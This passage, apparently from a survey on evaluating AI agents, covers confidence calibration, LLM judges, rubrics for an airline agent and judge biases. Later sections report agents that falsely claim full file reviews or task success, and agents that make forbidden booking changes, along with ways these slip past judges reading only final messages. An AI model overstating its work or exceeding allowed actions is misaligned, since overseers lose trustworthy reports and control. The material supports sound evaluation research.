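| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Step number only | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

The step number predicted success better than the agent's own forecast on every measure, for both models. It is predictive on these tasks because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue until they run out of steps. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest type, it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

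On HotpotQA, however, Qwen2.5 32B's stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did (0.59 against 0.56) but were less well calibrated. Neither difference was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step number ranked runs no better than chance because the runs were so short and similar. Gemini's stated forecasts ranked them significantly better than the step number did, but were still much worse calibrated.

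The baseline gives the same forecast to every run at a given step, so an airline can't use it to tell which of two agents about to change a booking at that step is more likely to be wrong. Its high AUROC doesn't reveal this limitation, because it comes entirely from comparing early steps, when success is still likely, with late ones.

This also affects how to interpret Llama's AUROC of 0.29. Llama's forecasts averaged about 0.6 in the first ten steps and more than 0.8 in the last ten, while its actual chance of success fell. This could push AUROC below 0.5 even if the model ranked runs correctly at each step. Computing AUROC separately for each step would show whether it did. Either way, a monitor that applied one threshold throughout the run would be most likely to predict success when Llama was most likely to fail.

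### Recalibration that removed the information

Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of Llama's forecasts from 0.65 to below 0.001, the lowest in the table, but the recalibrated forecasts are almost useless.

Isotonic regression can merge groups of scores but never reverse their order. Overall, Llama's higher forecasts went with lower success rates, so the best correction the method allowed was to replace them all with nearly the same value.

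Llama's recalibrated forecast has a Brier score of 0.098, which is no better than a constant forecast would get. Failed runs contribute more steps than successful ones, so only 11% of Llama's forecasts came from runs that succeeded. Always forecasting 0.11 would therefore also score 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.098.

Subtracting each forecast from 1 would reverse their order and raise the AUROC from 0.29 to 0.71. But a developer would need labelled runs to discover that the original order was wrong, and the reversal could fail with another model or task.

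Recalibration also did not remove the drift on HotpotQA. A single correction fitted to all steps together reduced Qwen2.5 32B's calibration error from 0.13 to 0.03, mostly by shrinking the gaps at early steps, but the overconfidence at late steps barely changed. An airline that needs reliable forecasts just before a booking therefore has to check calibration at that point.

Labels are still worth collecting. On these questions, as few as 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and 200 almost always improved it, but more labels did not improve discrimination.

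### Search tools and code tools

An agent's overconfidence may depend partly on which tools it uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a code interpreter. In their pilot study, access to web search made agents more overconfident, whether they were prompted to use the tool or trained to use it with reinforcement learning. Access to a code interpreter made agents less overconfident, and those trained with reinforcement learning were the least overconfident.

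Xuan and colleagues suggest that this comes from the kind of feedback the agent gets. Search results can be irrelevant or wrong and still seem to support an answer. Running a program gives a definite result, and a crash or an impossible number gives the agent a reason to doubt its work.

The two kinds of tool are usually used for different kinds of question, so the tasks could explain part of the contrast. The tool-based explanation does fit the HotpotQA runs, in which Gemini could only search and was overconfident at every step, but Lin and colleagues did not test Gemini without search.

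The airline's flight search is closer to an evidence tool, because it returns plausible options even when the agent enters the wrong date. A program that checks the drafted booking against the fare rules would be a verification tool, and it might make the agent's confidence more realistic.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

The most encouraging results come from learning how to combine the signals in a run, instead of choosing a rule in advance. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It has three steps:

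1. Record the probability of every token that the agent writes during a run.
2. Summarise these probabilities as 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, some how much it varies within a step, and some the first and last steps. Others describe the run's structure, such as its number of steps.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts success from the 48 numbers, using runs with known outcomes.

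The result has the same form as a linear probe, with a weight for each of the 48 numbers instead of each activation. The reduced version of HTC drops the numbers that contribute little by setting their weights to zero.

HTC can assign negative weights, so unlike isotonic regression, it can use a signal whose relationship to success is the opposite of what was expected. The weights can also differ between tasks. The first and last steps mattered most on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the weights were spread more evenly on the factual questions of SimpleQA. This fits Bouchard and Chauhan's finding that no single rule for combining turns works everywhere.

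Zhang and colleagues tested six models that provide token probabilities: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B. The table compares HTC with two simpler scores on three of their eight benchmarks. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very difficult expert questions.

| Score | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
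| Last step's token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

HTC had the highest AUROC on all three, though its lead on HLE was only 0.01 to 0.03. It improved calibration on HLE much more, but the comparison exaggerates that improvement. The agents got most HLE questions wrong, and temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so it could not have corrected overconfidence there. A constant score equal to the success rate would have been a stronger baseline on ECE, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

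HTC did better against other trained methods. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 labelled runs, its error was lower on average and varied less than that of neural networks and other more flexible models, which tended to overfit.

The correctness labels add further uncertainty because they came from a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge, which agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample. Most of the benchmarks consist of short-answer questions, which the agent answers by writing code that calls tools. None of the benchmarks involves a customer who changes their mind or a database that the agent can damage.

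### Using a trained calibrator on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a calibrator trained on one benchmark works on another, which would spare an airline from labeling hundreds of runs for every new task. The table compares the reduced version of the calibrator trained on a different benchmark with one trained on the target benchmark.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target |
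|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Transfer worked well between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both require the agent to look up facts. It also worked from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similar form of the answers.

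When transferred to HLE, the calibrator ranked runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its probabilities were far too high or too low. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company could reuse the calibrator's ranking and collect just enough labels to correct its probabilities. On GPQA, however, the ranking got worse too.

Zhang and colleagues trained one general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which was not among them. Its ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a calibrator trained on GAIA and 0.38 for the token probability of the last step. Its AUROC was 0.65, below the 0.69 of the calibrator trained on GAIA. An ECE of 0.12 is good for an unfamiliar task, but with an AUROC of 0.65, a failed run would still score higher than a successful one about a third of the time.

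HTC needs the token probabilities of every step, so it cannot run on closed models that withhold them. Its inputs also include the last step and the run's total length, so it can only score finished runs. An airline could use it to decide which completed bookings a person should check, but stopping a wrong booking before it is made would require a version trained on unfinished runs.

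## How LLM judges apply written criteria

An LLM judge doesn't need the agent's token probabilities or labelled runs. It can also identify a specific fault, such as a booking changed without the passenger's consent.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task, the output to assess and the criteria. It can also include a reference answer. The judge may return a result, an explanation of it, and suggestions for improving the output (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). The table shows the usual forms of the result.

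| Format | What the judge reads | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Two outputs for the same task | The better one, or a tie | The number of pairs grows quickly |
| Single grade | One output | A number on a scale | Small differences disappear, and grades can shift with a new judge model |
| Yes-or-no criteria | One output and a list of requirements | A verdict on each requirement | Somebody has to write the list |

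*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of the first two formats. Comparing 20 agents in pairs takes 190 comparisons per task, while grading them individually takes 20 grades. The paper also shows why a reference answer can help. GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong solution to a maths problem that it could solve on its own. It accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution in the prompt, and in 3 of 20 with one.

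When an LLM judges an agent, whoever sets up the judge also has to decide how much of the run it reads. The agent's final message is short, but the agent can claim a success there that never happened. The full trajectory contains more evidence but can be very long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 7,100 tokens for research reports and 49,400 for the trajectories of coding agents.

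A developer can shorten the trajectory before giving it to the judge, but the judge may then miss information it needs. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) kept at most 600 characters of each tool result and cut the middle out of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters. If a reservation record gives the fare class after the 600th character, the judge can't tell whether the ticket was basic economy. In Im's tests, however, restoring the missing text hardly changed how often the judge agreed with people.

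A judge can also collect evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, contrasts them with judges that score only the material in their prompt. An agent judge could look up the passenger's reservation before giving its verdict, but it would need access to the database and more model calls.

### From overall grades to lists of criteria

In 2023, LLM judges mostly gave preferences or broad grades. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. GPT-4's judgments matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. G-Eval, also from 2023, had the judge reason step by step before grading.

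A grade of 6 out of 10 doesn't show what was wrong, and a preference for one of two reports doesn't show whether either is good. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this lack of detail as the reason researchers moved to specific criteria. HealthBench (2025) has a separate checklist for each medical conversation. In a sample of 500 conversations, the checklists had 2 to 32 criteria, with an average of 11.5.

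Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, did the same for agents that write research reports. Their benchmark has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria. Some criteria cover what the user asked for, and others cover what a well-informed reader would expect. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user didn't ask about them.

### A rubric for the airline agent

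The airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for *τ-bench* is the basis for a short rubric covering the case of the economy passenger who wants a later flight.

| Criterion | Points | What the judge must read |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the booking to the flight the passenger chose | +5 | The passenger's messages, the search results, and the call that changed the booking, with its result |
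| Before that call, the agent listed the details and the passenger explicitly agreed | +3 | All messages before the call, in order |
| The agent asked which gift card or credit card to use | +2 | All the agent's messages before the call |
| The agent gave the passenger information that did not come from the passenger, the tools or the policy | −4 | Every message, every tool result and the policy |

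A judge that reads only the closing message can't check any of these lines reliably. The second line also depends on the order of events, since a "yes" after the change comes too late. The last line takes the most reading. A single invented fact triggers the penalty, so to rule one out the judge has to compare everything the agent told the passenger with everything the agent had seen.

Sharma and colleagues turn such verdicts into a score by adding up the points and dividing by the highest possible total:

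score = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the output fits the description and 0 if it does not. Penalties lower the total but don't affect the maximum, which is 10 in this rubric.

Suppose the agent lists the details, gets the user's approval and books the right flight, but charges the saved card without asking and promises a free meal that wasn't in any tool result. The run earns 5 + 3 + 0 − 4 = 4 points out of 10, a score of 0.4. If the judge misses the promise, the run earns 8 points, so one wrong verdict out of four doubles the score. If the judge catches the promise but wrongly credits the agent with asking about payment, the run earns 6. How much a mistake changes the score depends on the criterion's weight. The score of 0.4 is the share of available points earned, not a 40% chance that the run succeeded.

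The total can also hide a serious failure. An agent that books the wrong flight but does everything else properly earns 5 points, more than the agent that booked the right flight and invented a meal. Sharma and colleagues treat criteria worth 4 or 5 points, positive or negative, as mandatory and the rest as optional. They note that an answer scoring 60% could have dangerous gaps in the essentials or could be sound but lack polish. An airline could therefore reject any run that fails a mandatory criterion, whatever its total.

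### Why the criteria are narrow

Peng and colleagues argue that a single overall score easily hides critical errors in long outputs. They also prefer yes-or-no verdicts because people can label them reproducibly, whereas a scale needs every level defined and more subjective calibration. Two groups of people independently labelled their benchmark and agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts.

That agreement depended partly on removing bad criteria. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of the criteria in their source datasets because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some depended on taste, some needed information the judge didn't have, and some combined several conditions. One required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. By the same standard, "The agent was helpful and followed the policy" would be a poor criterion in the airline rubric, because it combines two conditions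 and doesn't define "helpful".

Sharma and colleagues tried adding a middle verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the points. Agreement between judges and human experts, measured as F1 averaged over the possible verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a third option gives people and judges another way to disagree, but the drop also means that partial credit adds noise to the score.

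Narrow criteria require more computation if the judge checks each one in a separate call, because it reads the whole trajectory each time. For a trajectory of 49,400 tokens and four criteria, the judge reads almost 200,000 tokens. A single call for the whole list uses fewer tokens, but *Mitigating Rubric Interference* found that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt. Separate calls are still the usual practice.

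### Who writes the criteria

Sharma and colleagues used three experts for each request. The first wrote the request and its criteria, the second reviewed them and helped the first revise them, and the third made an independent final check. The experts had a strong scientific or technical background and knew the subject, but they weren't necessarily specialists in it. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per request.

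Existing documents can reduce that work. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which draws many of its criteria from survey papers by experts. ResearchQA has 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question. An airline could similarly draw criteria from its policy, though the policy won't cover everything a passenger cares about.

Users and product teams know more about those things, but they often start with vague ideas. The practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) called their first quality goals "fluffy" and then worked to turn them into something they could assess. One found examples of strong and weak output more useful than numerical scores, because the examples showed which experience had gone wrong and why.

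Language models can write criteria quickly, but simple prompting gives mixed results. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, examined a dataset of model-written criteria in which most examples had at least seven. When they randomly removed a few and retrained a judge on the rest, accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points, so many of the criteria were redundant. Their own method starts from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better:

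1. A model analyses both answers and quotes the passages that support its analysis.
2. A second prompt turns the differences into a short list of criteria.
3. A judge applies the list to the same pair, and the researchers keep the list only if the judge picks the better answer.

For the airline, the pair could be two replies to the same passenger, one that mentions an invented meal and one that doesn't. The method still needs people or some other source to decide which answer is better, and it will reproduce any bias in those decisions. If people always chose the longer reply, a criterion that rewards length would pass the third step.

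LLM judges can agree less with people when a language model expands criteria written by experts. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifiers and examples to such criteria, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They think the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. By contrast, short examples in the original criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03.

### When a program is the better check

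A program can check some criteria without an LLM judge. Im describes a run in which an agent cancelled a passenger's reservation at their request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely and the LLM judge passed the run, but the benchmark's program failed it because the final database was wrong.

Im also tested a much simpler program that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. In a sample of 120 runs, people identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The program caught all 11, while a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini passed all of them. But the program didn't check the content of a change, so it missed 25 runs in which a change was due but the agent got the details or the timing wrong.

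Even this program has to be told in advance whether a change is due. A benchmark records that for every task, but an airline would have to specify it for each type of request. The airline could often write the rule as a program. Under the policy of Yao and colleagues, a passenger can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, and a business ticket at any time before the first flight. The database contains the booking time and fare class, so software can check both conditions without a judge. For an insured economy ticket booked more than 24 hours ago, the answer also depends on the passenger's reason for cancelling, which the software has to get from the conversation.

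Programs can also reject good work. *τ-bench* checks whether the agent told the customer a required amount by looking for an exact string such as "54.04", so an agent that wrote the amount in words would fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of 150 failure verdicts from five benchmarks were wrong. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, some programs didn't recognise valid alternative solutions. One task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The audit found no errors by the programs in WorkArena, another of the five, in 24 cases. It covered only runs marked as failures, so it doesn't estimate how often the benchmarks passed bad runs.

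*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) compared official verdicts with experts' verdicts on 496 tool-use tasks. The two disagreed on 18.5% of the tasks, and both programs and LLM judges made errors. The paper's alternative, Tool-Veritas, runs programs first. Each program checks one fact about the final state, such as whether a calendar entry exists, and a run fails if any required fact is wrong. An LLM judge then assesses only what the state can't show, such as whether the agent explained itself well, and it can't overturn a failed check. Tool-Veritas agreed with experts 95.5% of the time on the researchers' own tasks.

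*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests people and agents working together, divides the checking in a similar way. For the airline, a program could check that the fare rules allowed the change and that the payment card belonged to the passenger. The judge would check whether the passenger had agreed and whether the agent had invented anything.

### Why judges spread

A judge needs only text, so it can assess closed models and work by people. It can also accept different valid answers, such as two good research reports that share hardly any sentences. Zheng and colleagues added that a judge can explain its verdict. If the judge writes that the agent changed the booking before the passenger agreed, an employee can check that part of the transcript.

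Low cost is probably the biggest attraction of LLM judges. Im paid $5.10 to have GPT-4.1 mini read the policy and judge 2,160 runs twice each, or about a quarter of a cent per run. The experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 10.8 minutes per task, which at an assumed wage of $30 an hour costs $5.40, more than 2,000 times as much. But Im's judge passed all 11 forbidden changes, even with the policy in its prompt.

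Chehbouni and colleagues argue that LLM judges came into wide use before researchers had tested them properly. Most early studies validated a judge by its correlation with human ratings, but those ratings were often inconsistent, and the judges didn't always get the same instructions as the people. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 using a written definition. Later studies gave judges a different definition or none, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A high correlation therefore doesn't establish that the judge and the people were assessing the same quality.

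### How common judges are in practice

LLM judges are the usual choice in research on open-ended tasks. Sharma and colleagues list 14 earlier benchmarks for research agents, 11 of which use an LLM judge.

Companies use LLM judges less than human review to evaluate their agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Among respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot phase, 74% used human review to evaluate them, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39% combined a judge with human review.

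Only 31 people answered that question. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share that uses judges could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68%. This sample wasn't random, since Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through industry events, an online course and professional networks. The data are also from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

Every interviewed team that used a judge also kept human review. In some teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the responses that scored low and a random sample of those that scored high. The random sample can reveal errors in responses that scored high. Teams that build coding agents could use compilers and tests, but most other teams had no quick automatic check. For example, the mistakes of an LLM agent that handles insurance might be noticed only after a financial loss or a delay in a patient's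 approval.

*Results-Actionability Gap* likewise found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on human judgement. But human review is not necessarily more accurate than an LLM judge. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a business agent had completed its task. For one agent, people alone were right 67.9% of the time, the judge alone 75.6%, and the two together 82.1%. The study reports no significance tests, so these differences could partly be due to chance.

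## How LLM judges err

Some of an LLM judge's errors are random and change from one call to the next. Others are biases, which push its verdicts in the same direction every time. The effect of a bias depends on whether the judge compares two outputs or checks one output against a criterion.

| Bias | Comparing two outputs | Checking one criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Favours an output because of its position | No second output, but the order of grades or criteria can matter |
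| Length | Favours the longer output | A longer output has more passages that seem to meet the criterion |
| Own outputs | Favours text from the same or a related model | May accept mistakes the judge would make itself |
| Leniency | Largely cancels out, because both outputs benefit | Accepts work that fails the criterion |

### Order of presentation

An LLM judge should choose the same summary from a pair regardless of their order in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models summarised each article, and four judges compared every pair of summaries in both orders. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, 24% to 53% of the verdicts flipped, meaning the judge chose the same position both times and so picked a different summary.

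The table shows how often each judge chose the same position twice.

| Judge | Article before summaries: first position | Second position | Article after summaries: first position | Second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when a judge can't tell which summary is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this. Its judges compared texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students, and position affected the verdict mostly when the two texts were ranked close together.

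Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, with each pair in both orders, and measured

position bias = |Pr(the first output wins) − 0.5|

The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a low value can still be inconsistent, because favouring the first position on some pairs cancels out favouring the second on others. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-4o mini's bias by this measure was only (0.17 − 0.11)/2 = 0.03, although 28% of its verdicts flipped.

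Position bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.04 on MT-Bench. On news summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the order affected this judge's verdicts. The model favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first in only one.

The standard remedy for position bias, also used in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), is to have the judge compare the outputs in both orders. If it picks a different output each time, averaging the two verdicts counts it as undecided. This removes the advantage of position, but it requires twice as many judgments and doesn't reveal which output is better when the verdicts conflict. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies containing advertisements, and on average 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order was swapped.

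Zarei and colleagues also tried to prevent flips by having the judges compare summaries on four separate criteria, write an analysis before deciding, and answer "equal" if they saw no difference. Compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the "equal" option, this reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because they mostly called the summaries equal. The study had no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts became more accurate.

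Judging one output at a time prevents a judge from favoring an output because of its position in a comparison. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the grades in a rubric can also bias a judge. It proposes repeating the assessment with the grades in different orders, so that each grade appears equally often in each position. This takes ten calls for a five-point scale.

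### Preference for length

In the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner. To control for length, they gave each summary a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words, and if the draft was more than 10% off target, the model received the count and tried again. The average length difference between winner and loser fell from about 13 words to one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

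Not all of that drop is bias, because a longer summary can contain more of the article's important facts, and a good judge should reward that.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. The task may explain the contrast, since two summaries of one article differ largely in how much they include, while two answers to a question can differ in many other ways. Newer models can't explain it, because both studies used GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B.

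*BabelJudge* (2026) defines trajectory-length bias as a judge's preference for longer agent runs even when the extra steps add nothing. Advani reports something similar on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Judges treated many calls to the apps as a sign that the agent had finished, even if it had only looked things up. An airline agent that searches for flights twenty times could likewise be judged to have finished without ever changing the booking.

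### Preference for the judge's own outputs

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise and favour their own outputs when they act as evaluators. This bias is hard to separate from a real difference in quality, since a model's own outputs may be the best ones. Zarei and colleagues therefore used GPT-OSS-120B both to write summaries and to judge them, and compared its verdicts with those of other judges. Overall, it did not favour its own summaries more than the other judges did. The result covers one model on one task, so it doesn't rule out the bias elsewhere.

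Some indirect evidence suggests that favouritism towards related models is not widespread among judges. Peng and colleagues had 18 judges check coding runs by agents based on four models. The judges' accuracy rankings were similar whichever model had produced the runs, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Widespread favouritism would probably have lowered those correlations, but a bias in one or two judges would hardly have affected them.

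A company can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different developer than the agent's. The layout of the prompt may also matter, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation.

### Leniency

*OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a computer. In every model family, the most common error was to accept an unfinished task as complete. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku caught more failures than most judges but also rejected more real successes. Verdicts depended far more on the agent's account of what it did than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success was especially likely to pass.

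Advani found the same problem in customer service. Five judges from 2024 and 2025 read about 300 runs, including false successes, which are failed runs that the agent had reported as finished. Across five prompts, the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges also rated false successes as more complete than runs in which the agent reported failure.

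Removing the agent's closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message accounted for only part of the problem. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But the classifier needed labelled runs from the same kind of service. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa.

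Judges can also be too strict. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that rejected completed tasks because the final screenshot didn't show the change, for example after the agent had deleted an item from a database. A stricter prompt would probably make this error more common.

### Judging from the final message

An agent's final message can mislead by omitting how much the agent left unchecked, even if every fault it reports is real. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to plan work from a software team's backlog, check mathematical proofs, or review code for security, infrastructure or release problems. The files fitted into every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped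 its review.

A program checked which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result. Even by this generous test, the twelve models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

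| Agent | Runs | Incomplete | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |
| All twelve models | 1,140 | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files that some agents left unread. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed even more, 77%, but they warned the user in their reports.

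When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the share of complete reviews rose, but 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading. They designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler collections of files did not reliably cause the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to agent work in general.

A judge that reads only the final message can't tell a true claim of a full review from a false one, and a better judge model wouldn't help, because the message doesn't contain the evidence. In these tests, the agent opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have reviewed everything in 409. Even if it also claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, more than half of such claims were false.

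Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how a test can hide this. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, some of which left the final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. That looks like partial success, but the judge would have flagged the correct versions equally often, since the text it read was identical. A fairer measure subtracts those false alarms:

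paired discrimination = Pr(flag | faulty run) − Pr(flag | same run without the fault)

This figure was exactly zero for the judge that saw only the reply. It rose to 0.69 when the judge could read every step but was asked only about the reply, and to 1.00 when it was told to check each step. The judge clearly needed both the full record and an instruction to check it. The support desk was a small, artificial environment, so real runs would probably be harder to judge.

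A program can sometimes supply the missing evidence. For example, it can find unread files just by comparing the list of files in the task with those the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues gave their own judge, Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's report and the program's list of unread files. The judge decided only whether the report had disclosed that the agent hadn't read them.

### How accurately judges check single criteria

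A judge can misread the evidence even when it has the whole record. Peng and colleagues used RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 human-labeled checks, to measure how often this happens. In each check, the judge reads one output and decides whether it meets one criterion. Of the checks, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern coding runs, which average about 49,000 tokens.

The score is balanced accuracy:

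balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of met criteria accepted + share of unmet criteria rejected)

Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria and average the results. They use it because 83% of the coding criteria were met, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Weakest category | Coding runs | Weakest category |
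|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | Numbers and facts, 93.8% | 86.5% | Planning, 83.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | Numbers, 90.4% | 84.3% | Planning, 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | Facts, 90.3% | 85.0% | Tools, 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | Logic, 86.4% | 89.4% | Task, 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | Numbers, 85.0% | 83.0% | Tools, 72.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | Logic, 83.9% | 71.6% | Rules, 66.8% |
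| Human annotators | 94.5% | | 90.5% | |

The best judges were about as accurate as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on coding runs, at 89.4%. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the final labels came from the same annotators' verdicts after the researchers had settled the disagreements.

Overall, the 18 judges did worst on logic and facts in research reports, and on tool use and project rules in coding runs. Checking a tool rule can mean reading every tool call, while checking a report's format may take only a glance at its headings. The coding results are less precise because only 145 of the criteria were unmet, spread over four categories.

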